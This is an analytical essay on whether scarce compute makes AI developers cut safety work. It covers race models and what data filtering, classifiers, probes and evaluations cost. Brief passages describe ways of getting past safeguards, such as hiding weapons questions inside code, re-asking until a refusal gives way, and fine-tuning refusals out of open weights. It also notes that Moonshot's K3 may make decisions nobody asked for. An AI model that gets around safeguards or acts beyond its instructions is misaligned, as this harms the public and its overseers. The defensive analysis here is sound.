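Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published several papers in November 2026 that model how an AI developer divides its compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) divides it among capability research, safety research and serving customers, starting with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Because the shares add up to 100%, any increase for safety has to come from capability research or from serving customers.

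Those shares are assumptions. The nearest real figure Gan cites is from Anthropic, which put about 6% of its research compute into safety in one week of 2026. The share of its total compute would be lower, because research compute excludes the chips that serve customers. The figure also covers only one week, at a company with over a million H100-equivalents.

A constrained developer may be unable to free up compute for safety work by serving customers less. Z.ai served so few customers in early 2025 that almost any chip it gave to safety had to come from research.

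Under Gan's assumptions, cutting safety research is a poor way to catch up. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of research compute. If a developer in this scenario dropped safety research and moved the 5% into capability research, capability research would go about 5% faster (√(55/50) ≈ 1.05). Gan models an 18-month period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The extra compute would shorten that period by about half a month. Safety knowledge would grow half as fast, since Gan assumes that half of it comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use.

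### Fixed and proportional costs

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10:

| | Leader (100 units) | Follower (10 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Test program with a fixed cost of 2 units | 2% of budget | 20% of budget |
| Compute left after the test program | 98 units | 8 units |
| Measure that costs 1% of training | 1% of training | 1% of training |

The test program takes up ten times as large a share of the follower's budget as of the leader's, and running it widens the gap between them from 10-fold to just over 12-fold. The measure that uses 1% of training does not change the gap.

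Whether a developer that is behind loses more from diverting compute also depends on whether the diversion is measured in units or as a percentage of each developer's compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes that performance grows as a power of the compute spent on it, and often uses a square root in its examples. With a square root, taking one unit from each developer lowers the leader's performance by 0.5% and the follower's by 5%, while taking 1% of each developer's compute lowers both by 0.5%.

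Building a realistic computer network for cyberattack tests, or hiring biologists to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous, costs about the same for any developer. The cost of filtering training data grows with the amount of data, and the cost of filtering answers grows with the number of customers. Running a set of tests falls in between, because the number of tasks is the same for everyone but a smaller model needs less compute for each one. A developer that releases models more often also has to pay for the tests more often.

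The 20% in the table comes from made-up budgets, and a fixed cost could take a much smaller share of a real one. A hypothetical $5 million test program would have taken 0.1% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, compared with 2.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 3.5% of MiniMax's $141 million. The burden would have been much heavier for the two Chinese companies, but not impossible. A developer can also run half the tests for roughly half the running cost, so scarcity could easily lead developers to test less rather than not at all.

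### What customers and investors reward

MiniMax and Z.ai both spent several times their revenue in 2025, so they needed investors as well as customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for AI companies, argues that start-ups under intense pressure to raise revenue are the least free to make safety investments that bring benefits only in the long run. It also argues that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophic risks.

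The same study predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to spend considerable amounts to prevent many ordinary accidents, because that kind of safety is hard to separate from product quality. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files will lose customers. Moonshot warns that K3 may make decisions nobody asked for, which is both a safety problem and a product defect. But customers can't easily tell whether Moonshot tested if K3 could help with biological weapons, and they have little commercial reason to ask.

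When chips are scarce, tests for severe misuse are the most vulnerable to cuts, because much of their cost is fixed and they bring in little revenue. Training a model to follow instructions reliably should be much less vulnerable, because customers pay for it.

### Racing to the Precipice

Economists and philosophers have also built formal models of AI races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

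A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The model leaves out compute budgets and assumes that safety slows teams down.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risk. With n teams, a team of capability c chooses

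s = c / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. This fits the claim that developers who are behind cut safety most. But the more capable team still wins, and under the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, the weaker team's low safety level never affects the outcome. That assumption suits a race to a single decisive invention, but not today's market, where followers release their models too and a model four months behind the best can still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

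When all capabilities are public, the second team gains nothing by cutting safety. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, which is 0.6. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below 0.3. Its AI would then work less than 30% of the time, for an expected payoff of at most 0.3. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5 whenever the leader's AI works, which happens 60% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.3.

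The leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A follower that catches up can therefore make the race more dangerous even if its own safety level doesn't fall, because the leader's does. The assumption of public information probably describes today's race better, at least for models already on the market, because developers publish benchmark scores and anyone can test a released model.

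### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Jensen and colleagues do include a compute budget. Each player in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants. Safety means the odds that the player avoids a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The exponents α and β determine how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and θ sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A player's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

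When the players are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β. A higher price leads players to buy less compute for both purposes. If they cut both by half, safety changes by a factor of 0.5^(α − θβ). Take α = β = 0.5 and odds of 4 to 1. If θ is 2, halving the compute improves the odds to about 5.7 to 1, or 85%, because the weaker systems are so much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen to 3.4 to 1, or 77%. (Jensen and colleagues word the condition the other way round in their introduction, but their derivation gives this version.)

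Scarcity could make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on how much harder safety gets as models improve, which Jensen and colleagues don't estimate. If it gets much harder, a general shortage of chips should make AI safer.

But DeepSeek and Moonshot have less compute than their rivals, which is different from a general shortage, and the results for unequal players are less reassuring. When θ is low, cheaper compute for the more productive player widens the gap between them and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety. When θ is high, the weaker player has a strong incentive to cut corners anyway.

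A moderate advantage in the price of compute can lower the chance of a safe outcome, but a very large one brings that chance close to 100%. Rivals can no longer compete, so the player with the cheapest compute can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that only the winner is rewarded, but a company can also earn money by selling slightly weaker models at a fifth of the price. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them.

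### More resources for every firm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays a firm, which reduces its chance of reaching AGI first. The paper finds that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms favor speed more and the risk of catastrophe rises.

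Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer because developers can spend more on both safety and capability, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. Firms then keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

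Scarcity therefore crowds out safety when a market has few firms and reduces risk when it has many. This again concerns resources per firm across the whole industry, so we can't directly infer from it what one poor firm does among rich ones.

Even the effect of adding competitors isn't settled. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) finds that adding players reduces recklessness. The players all end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines which levels can last. If that is right, whether any developer is willing to skip precautions matters more than how many are short of chips.

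### Gan's half-speed follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, but its safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's.

In the model, safety knowledge S multiplies the danger of later models by e^(−S). The leader gains about 1.03 units in a year, which reduces the danger to 36% of what it would otherwise be. The follower gains half as much, which reduces it to 60%. So after a year, the follower's models would be about 1.7 times as dangerous as the leader's at the same capability and pace of progress.

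Gan (2026) chose the factor of one half in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and lists it as an assumption, so the scenario is not evidence that followers neglect safety. Its other main inputs are also judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

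The factor of one half also doesn't follow from a shortage of chips. In Gan's allocation model, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, whatever the total. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would learn just as fast as the leader if both gave 5% to safety. If the amount mattered instead, the follower would learn about two-thirds as fast under the same formula. It matters a great deal which assumption is closer to the truth, and this is another form of the fixed-cost question.

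Gan tests what changes if the follower matches the leader's safety research. When both countries pause capability research for 12 months, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 27% to about 21%. The calculation can't show how much safety research real followers do.

### People who fall behind in an experiment

There is a little evidence on how people behave when they are losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an AI race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had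 a 20% chance of ending after each further one.

Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often. This fits the scarcity argument, but the evidence is thin. Fernández Domingos and Han planned to test whether the maximum risk or players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and found support for neither. They looked at race position only afterwards. When both players had just chosen Safe, the effect of position was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect was weaker or reversed.

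The clearest finding was that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. The players also had equal resources and fell behind because of their own and their opponents' choices, so a losing player isn't quite the same as a company that can't get chips.

### Leaders race too

Companies with plenty of compute also have reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal labs competing for a commercial prize. In the model, the labs get through the dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch that stage to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

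Two forces drive the labs in this model. Each lab wants to beat the others to the prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk in the main scenario to competition for the prize, averaging over the two orders in which the two forces can be removed. If one lab slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a rule that applied to every lab.

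None of these labs is poorer than the others, so a race can produce danger without any lab being short of compute. However, Gan holds each lab's safety effort fixed, so the result concerns speed and can't show which lab would cut safety first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A rushed test at a constrained developer therefore isn't enough to show that scarcity was the cause without a comparison to richer developers under similar pressure.

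### A developer far behind may gain little

A developer with no real chance of winning might not bother to cut safety. We can check this roughly using the payoffs in Jensen and colleagues' model. Let q be a player's chance of winning and d the harm a disaster does to that player, with winning worth 1. A 1% gain in performance raises the chance of winning by q(1 − q) percentage points, and avoiding a disaster is worth q + d. When the risk of disaster is small, the player would therefore accept up to q(1 − q)/(q + d) percentage points of extra risk for that gain.

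For two players, with performance growing as the square root of compute, this gives:

| Compute relative to the rival | Chance of winning | Extra risk accepted if d = 0 | Extra risk accepted if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 76% | 0.24 points | 0.10 points |
| Equal | 50% | 0.50 points | 0.17 points |
| One tenth | 24% | 0.76 points | 0.15 points |
| One hundredth | 9% | 0.91 points | 0.08 points |

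If a developer would lose only its chance at the prize in a disaster (d = 0), it becomes more reckless the further behind it is, because it has less to lose. If it would also lose as much as winning is worth (d = 1), the temptation to be reckless is strongest for developers that are level or somewhat behind, and weakest for one with a hundredth of its rival's compute.

So the objection holds only for a developer that expects to suffer from a disaster. Bankruptcy limits what a small company can lose, which lowers its d, while legal liability and a founder's own fear of catastrophe raise it.

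A follower can also let others take the first risks. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can push companies to release AI too early, but that companies may also delay release to learn from their rivals' experience. A developer that is months behind because it lacks chips learns from some of that experience without choosing to wait.

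## The case that a follower can afford safety

A developer that trails the leaders by several months doesn't have to invent its own safety methods, because leading developers and public researchers have published many, and some have released the software too. The leaders also reach dangerous capabilities first, so a follower can get an idea of what its next model may be able to do before training it. If this view is right, the scarcity argument fails at its first step, because many safety measures use so few chips and so little staff time that a developer gains almost nothing by skipping them.

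Researchers have measured what several of these measures cost, so the claim is fairly easy to test.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A model that has never read about engineering viruses can't easily explain how to do it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

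Their filter has two stages. A keyword search flags documents that contain at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on risky biology. This flags about 8% of documents. A small classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) then checks only those documents and discards the ones it rates as dangerous. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

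The two-stage filter took 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP used to train a model. Preparation accounted for about 70% of the filter's compute, and included having a 70-billion-parameter model write and label examples for the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, so a follower could skip some of this work.

Filtering looks more demanding when measured in chip time. It used 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,900 chip-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. That is 18% rather than 0.83%, probably because a keyword search and a small classifier leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. But the chip time needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model. At the same rate, filtering the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take about 170,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour that is $350,000,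 or roughly 3% of the cost of the final run. A developer also has to filter a data set only once, even if it trains many models on that data.

The filter worked well on the knowledge it targeted. On a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34 to 37%. When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones 24 to 27%. Average scores on general tests hardly changed.

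The effect also persists after release, when anyone can train an open-weight model further. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of risky biology papers. That attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could train for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good training data would be harder to get than chips, since the research datasets they used had cost over $200,000 to make.

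These results have important limits. The models were small, handled only text and had no training as assistants. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to use it, so the filtered models could still answer a question when given the relevant passage. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore recover much of the missing knowledge. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, stopped models from answering from a supplied passage, but no defense withstood further training combined with such a passage.

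Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cyberattacks, because attack skills overlap with the programming skills that constrained developers sell. Moonshot nevertheless removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

### Filtering what users ask and what the model answers

A developer that runs its own model for customers can also screen the traffic. In the system behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks users' messages and another checks the model's answers. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on written rules that allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from 86% to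 4.4%. It also increased compute costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

A developer short of chips would feel a 23.7% increase. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced it sharply:

| System | Compute relative to the first system | Serious breaches per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers | 100% | 18.7 |
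| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 |

The last three breach rates come from only two, five and one successful attacks, so the differences between them may be chance. The compute column shows each system's compute as a share of the first system's, not the model's. The first system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, and the newest system uses 3.5% as much compute as the first, so it adds about 0.8%. This fits Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1%.

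Most of the final saving comes from the probe. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds them up:

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion. In a month-long trial, the probe passed 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

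Z.ai spent about $9 million on inference compute in the first half of 2025. If Anthropic's percentages applied to Z.ai, the original classifiers would have cost it about $2.2 million in those six months, and the new system would have cost less than $100,000.

### Free safeguard models

A developer can download a safety filter instead of building one. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard under a license that allows commercial use. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes models in three sizes that cover 119 languages and classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team trained one version on 1.19 million examples to classify whole messages and answers. Another version checks an answer token by token as the main model generates it.

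A separate filter is relatively expensive for a sparse model. Arithmetic per token grows with the number of active parameters, so a filter with 8 billion does 62% as much as DeepSeek's V4-Flash with its 13 billion. The accuracy figures below come from *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which compares free filters on answers in many languages. They are F1 scores, which fall both when a filter misses harmful answers and when it flags harmless ones:

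| Qwen3Guard size | F1 score (out of 100) | Added arithmetic on V4-Flash | Added arithmetic on V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74.2 | 5% | 1% |
| 4 billion | 78.1 | 31% | 8% |
| 8 billion | 77.6 | 62% | 16% |

The smallest filter scores only about four points below the best and adds very little computation. It also beats larger free models from American companies on this test, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 (65.8) and Google's 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma (50.4).

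Developers can also use Qwen3Guard in reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for answers that Qwen3Guard rates as safe. The Qwen team found that this made a model much safer while keeping it helpful.

But Qwen3Guard is mainly a tool for moderating ordinary content. Its categories include violence, sexual content, self-harm, personal information, copyright and politically sensitive falsehoods. Making weapons falls under violence, and hacking under non-violent crime. A good score on those categories is weak evidence that it would stop an expert who hides a question about nerve agents inside a computer program. Attackers used that method to get past Anthropic's first classifiers, even though Anthropic built them specifically for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A follower that gets ordinary moderation for free still has to do more work to protect against skilled attackers.

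### What a round of tests costs

Running an existing test is usually cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which checks whether agents behave safely in about 1,000 everyday tasks, lists costs of $50 to $500 per model, though its prices and token counts imply about $1,050 for the most expensive one. Agent benchmarks generally cost more. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running nine models through nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or $4,400 per model. Agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a reliable result might take eight runs and cost $36,000 per model.

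AISI's cyberattack tests are closer to what a safety framework requires. One simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to attack. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The low prices of Chinese models also make them cheap to test.

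Developers can save money by limiting the tokens a model may use on each task, but this makes the model look safer than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the best models reliably completed cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million. Even the larger limit is affordable. AISI's comparison used 70 short cyber tasks with five attempts at each, which at 50 million tokens per attempt comes to at most 17.5 billion tokens, or about $15,000 at the Opus rate and $210 at V4-Pro's.

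Staff cost far more than compute in safety work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that equipping the US government's CAISI for all its tasks would cost up to $84 million a year, including $24.6 million to develop tests and standards and $13.7 million to run tests and monitor the field. Compute accounts for only about 7% of the total, while each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. A company needs much less, since CAISI also writes standards, deals with foreign governments and tests many developers' models.

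Some tests also need human subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations in which novices carry out a harmless stand-in for part of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much the model helps. These trials need laboratories, participants and expert supervisors, but hardly any chips.

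Based on these figures, a serious program would cost one developer roughly $4 million a year, before any trials with human subjects. Ten specialists at IFP's rate would cost $3.5 million. Attacking the developer's own safeguards would add about $350,000 if it took as long as the attacks on Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which lasted 1,736 hours, or about one person's working year. Running the tests might add tens of thousands of dollars per model. The total agrees with the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, which puts thorough testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year. It is also close to the hypothetical $5 million program that would have taken 2.3% of Z.ai's research compute spending, although almost none of the $4 million would be spent on compute.

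### Who has to pay for what

Safety work falls into three groups by cost:

| Group | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to copy | Filtering training data, moderating a hosted service, running published tests | The methods are public, and running them costs thousands of dollars or a few percent of training or inference |
| Costly, but public institutes can share it | Building simulated networks, writing expert biology tests, working out how to run trials with novices | One institute can do the work once and use it on many developers' models |
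| Costly for each developer | Attacking its own safeguards, fitting probes to each model, testing thoroughly before release, studying new behavior in its own models | The results apply to one model, or the work needs access that outsiders lack |

Sharing makes most sense for tests that take a long time to build. IFP expects a good set of tests to last many years before needing major updates. Some cooperation is also politically possible, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists better tests for dangerous capabilities as an area of shared global interest.

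An institute can't publish its best tests, because developers could then train on the answers. It has to run them itself, and so far the tests have often come too late. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had released the weights, when nobody could recall them. Shared testing could replace a developer's own only if the developer gave the institute access before release and was willing to act on the results.

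The work each developer must do itself has no obvious upper limit. The low costs above cover known methods against known dangers and exclude research on how to control models that nobody has built yet. Gan cites two much larger benchmarks for safety spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Z.ai's research compute alone would have been $72 million a year.

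### Objections

**Hosted filters don't protect downloaded weights.** Anyone who runs a model on their own chips can leave out the filter and train away the refusals. AISI found that V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, and got past the refusals by asking again a few times. This objection is correct, and it means that the developers most in need of cheap protection can't rely on the cheapest kind. Z.ai has a similar problem with closed deployments, since most of its 2025 revenue came from models running on customers' own infrastructure.

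Data filtering is a partial answer because its effect stays in the weights. A developer can also keep its most dangerous model on its own servers, but that takes inference chips, and DeepSeek didn't have enough to serve V4-Pro widely. A chip shortage can therefore weaken safety by making open release more attractive, even when the developer can afford every safeguard.

**Copied methods may not fit a different model.** Anthropic's probe reads Claude's activations, so DeepSeek would have to train its own for each new model. This would take little computing, but someone would have to collect examples of attacks and check that the probe catches them. Data filtering and Qwen3Guard work on text, so they don't depend on a model's design, but a text filter won't catch dangerous instructions in a photograph or video, both of which K3 can read. If a developer removes dangerous biology from its web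 data and then distills a stronger model by training on its answers about biology, some of the knowledge may come back unless the developer filters those answers too.

**A follower close behind the leaders has little time to learn from their safety work.** AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Safety methods can take longer than 4 to 7 months to reach the point where they need little compute. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use weapons of mass destruction. A follower 4 to 7 months behind would have reached that level between September and December. Cunningham and colleagues published the low-compute classifiers the following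 January.

The follower could still have copied the original classifiers, which Anthropic had described in February 2025, before Opus 4 came out. They would have required roughly 24% extra compute instead of 1%. So a follower with a short lag still has something to copy, but it needs more compute to use it. Data filtering has a stricter deadline, because a developer has to do it before the main training run, months before it can test the finished model.

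**Skilled staff may be scarcer than chips.** IFP's figures support this, since people account for most of the cost of testing. Ten specialists at $350,000 each would have added about 2% to Z.ai's annual staff costs and 6% to MiniMax's, so both companies could have afforded them. Finding them is harder because few people understand both virology and language models, and more can't be trained quickly, even with more money. Public institutes can help by letting many developers draw on the same experts.

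But the leaders' testers are struggling too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some people who test American models complain that they now get days instead of weeks before a release. They also say that larger security tests are becoming too expensive to build. More chips would help with the cost but not the lack of time, which comes from release schedules.

### What a small compute budget can explain

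A shortage of compute can't explain why a developer would run a hosted service without a filter for the most dangerous requests, because a small free filter adds a few percent to inference compute and a probe adds much less. It also can't explain a failure to run standard tests and publish the results, when the computing costs a few thousand dollars for a model that cost millions to train. Writing down in advance what the company will do if a test goes badly requires no compute.

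The case for data filtering is less clear. A developer might reasonably doubt that a result from 6.9-billion-parameter models holds for a model with over a trillion, or worry that filtering would remove useful biology knowledge. Those are scientific reasons to leave it out. Filtering would use about 3% as much compute as the final training run, and a smaller share of all the compute the developer uses for research.

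A shortage of compute is a better excuse for not running a large separate classifier on all of a small, sparse model's traffic, since the classifier could increase the computation by half. It can also explain why a follower's safety research program is smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, especially if that research requires training many experimental models. It can explain some decisions to release weights too, since a developer without enough inference chips may have no other way to reach many users.

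When a developer hasn't run a trial with novices or had experts attack its safeguards, the reason is usually a shortage of staff, money or time. If it lacked the staff, more chips alone would not lead it to do this testing.

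## The case that rules, customers and founders' aims decide more than compute

If a developer leaves out a filter that would add 1% to its costs, a lack of chips is probably not the reason. The law may not require the filter, buyers may not ask for it, or the people in charge may not care much about the danger. On this view, two developers with the same compute can treat safety very differently, and giving more chips to the careless one would not improve its safety work.

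### Anthropic's early years

Anthropic is the obvious test case because its founders left OpenAI in 2021 to build a company around AI safety, and for several years it had far less money than its rivals. Anthropic had raised about $700 million by spring 2022. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly committed another $10 billion in January 2023, while Google was designing its own AI chips.

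Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's compute begin at the end of 2024:

| H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | 90% interval | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 1.19 million |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 1.58 million |

At the end of 2024, OpenAI and DeepMind each had about twice as much compute as Anthropic. The spending gap between OpenAI and Anthropic was wider. OpenAI paid $6.8 billion for cloud compute that year, and Anthropic paid $2.5 billion. Anthropic only just counts as compute-constrained in 2024, though judging by its funding, it was probably further behind before that.

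Anthropic did a lot of safety work in those years, much of it with little compute. In 2022 it paid people to attack its models and published nearly 39,000 of their attempts. That December it introduced constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers against written principles, so fewer people have to read and label harmful text. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a major developer, which committed it to repeating its tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective training compute grew fourfold. A month later its interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, published an influential analysis of a one-layer network.

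Anthropic also says it had a working version of Claude in summer 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude came out the following March. If Anthropic's account is right, it gave up a chance to be first. A company with few chips for serving users had less to gain from an early launch, so principle may not have been the only reason for the delay.

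A safety team can evidently run short of compute at a company that has plenty, if the company uses it for other work. OpenAI had about twice Anthropic's compute and had promised its research on controlling superintelligent AI a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023. Jan Leike, who led that research, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He joined Anthropic the same month to lead a new safety team, according to Contrary Research.

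### How Anthropic came to coding

Anthropic's biggest coding product was partly an accident. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) recounts that Claude Code began as a side project by one employee, Boris Cherny. It spread so fast inside the company that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it. Limited resources also seem to explain part of Anthropic's focus on coding. The company sold mainly to businesses and didn't build image or video generators, and its models were already popular with programmers in 2024.

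Claude Code went on general sale in May 2025 and was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Product School's *Anthropic Head of Design on Claude Code's Evolution* (2026). Coding revenue therefore can't have paid for Anthropic's safety work from 2021 to 2024, which investors funded.

### Could another developer do the same?

Anthropic is a poor model for other compute-constrained developers today. It had just closed a $65 billion funding round when Product School interviewed its designer in June 2026. It still has less compute than OpenAI, and Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes an OpenAI memo that describes Anthropic as "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve." But OpenAI estimates in the same memo that Anthropic will have 7 to 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2027, about four times what OpenAI had at the end of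 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai have nowhere near that much capacity.

The later money doesn't undo the earlier evidence, because Anthropic published its safety framework when it was much poorer. There are better reasons to doubt that others could follow it:

- Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, so investors had grounds to expect a leading developer. Few start-ups get $700 million before they have a product.
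- Some early investors backed Anthropic because they feared AI. Jaan Tallinn, who led its first funding round, has funded research on existential risk for years. For Anthropic, safety work helped to raise money and recruit staff, which it might not do for a company in Beijing or Paris.
- Anthropic could buy more chips as soon as it had the money. Export controls mean that DeepSeek often can't.

We also pay attention to Anthropic because it succeeded, and comparisons of developers would leave out a careful start-up that ran out of money in 2023.

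The case shows that a developer with roughly half its rivals' compute, or less, can do a great deal of safety work if its leaders want to. It can't show what happens when a developer has only a tenth or a thirtieth of their compute.

### xAI had the chips

Elon Musk's company xAI is the opposite case, since Epoch AI counts it among the best-resourced developers. It had an estimated 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about three times what Anthropic had a year earlier. In 2026 xAI had so much spare compute that it rented a data center to Anthropic.

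xAI's safety record is weak all the same. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and then missed its own deadline for the final version. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts after a change to its instructions. A day later xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, and published one only in August, along with the overdue framework. That summer the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index gave xAI a D and Anthropic a C+. Writing a framework and checking how Grok behaves after an edit to its instructions both take hardly any compute.

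A defender of the scarcity argument could reply that compute should be measured relative to rivals. By that measure, xAI was more constrained than Anthropic, with about 35% as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, compared with Anthropic's 54% a year earlier. xAI was also a latecomer, founded in 2023. These facts may explain its great haste, but they don't explain the missing tests, because a developer that rents out a data center has enough chips to run a few thousand test questions.

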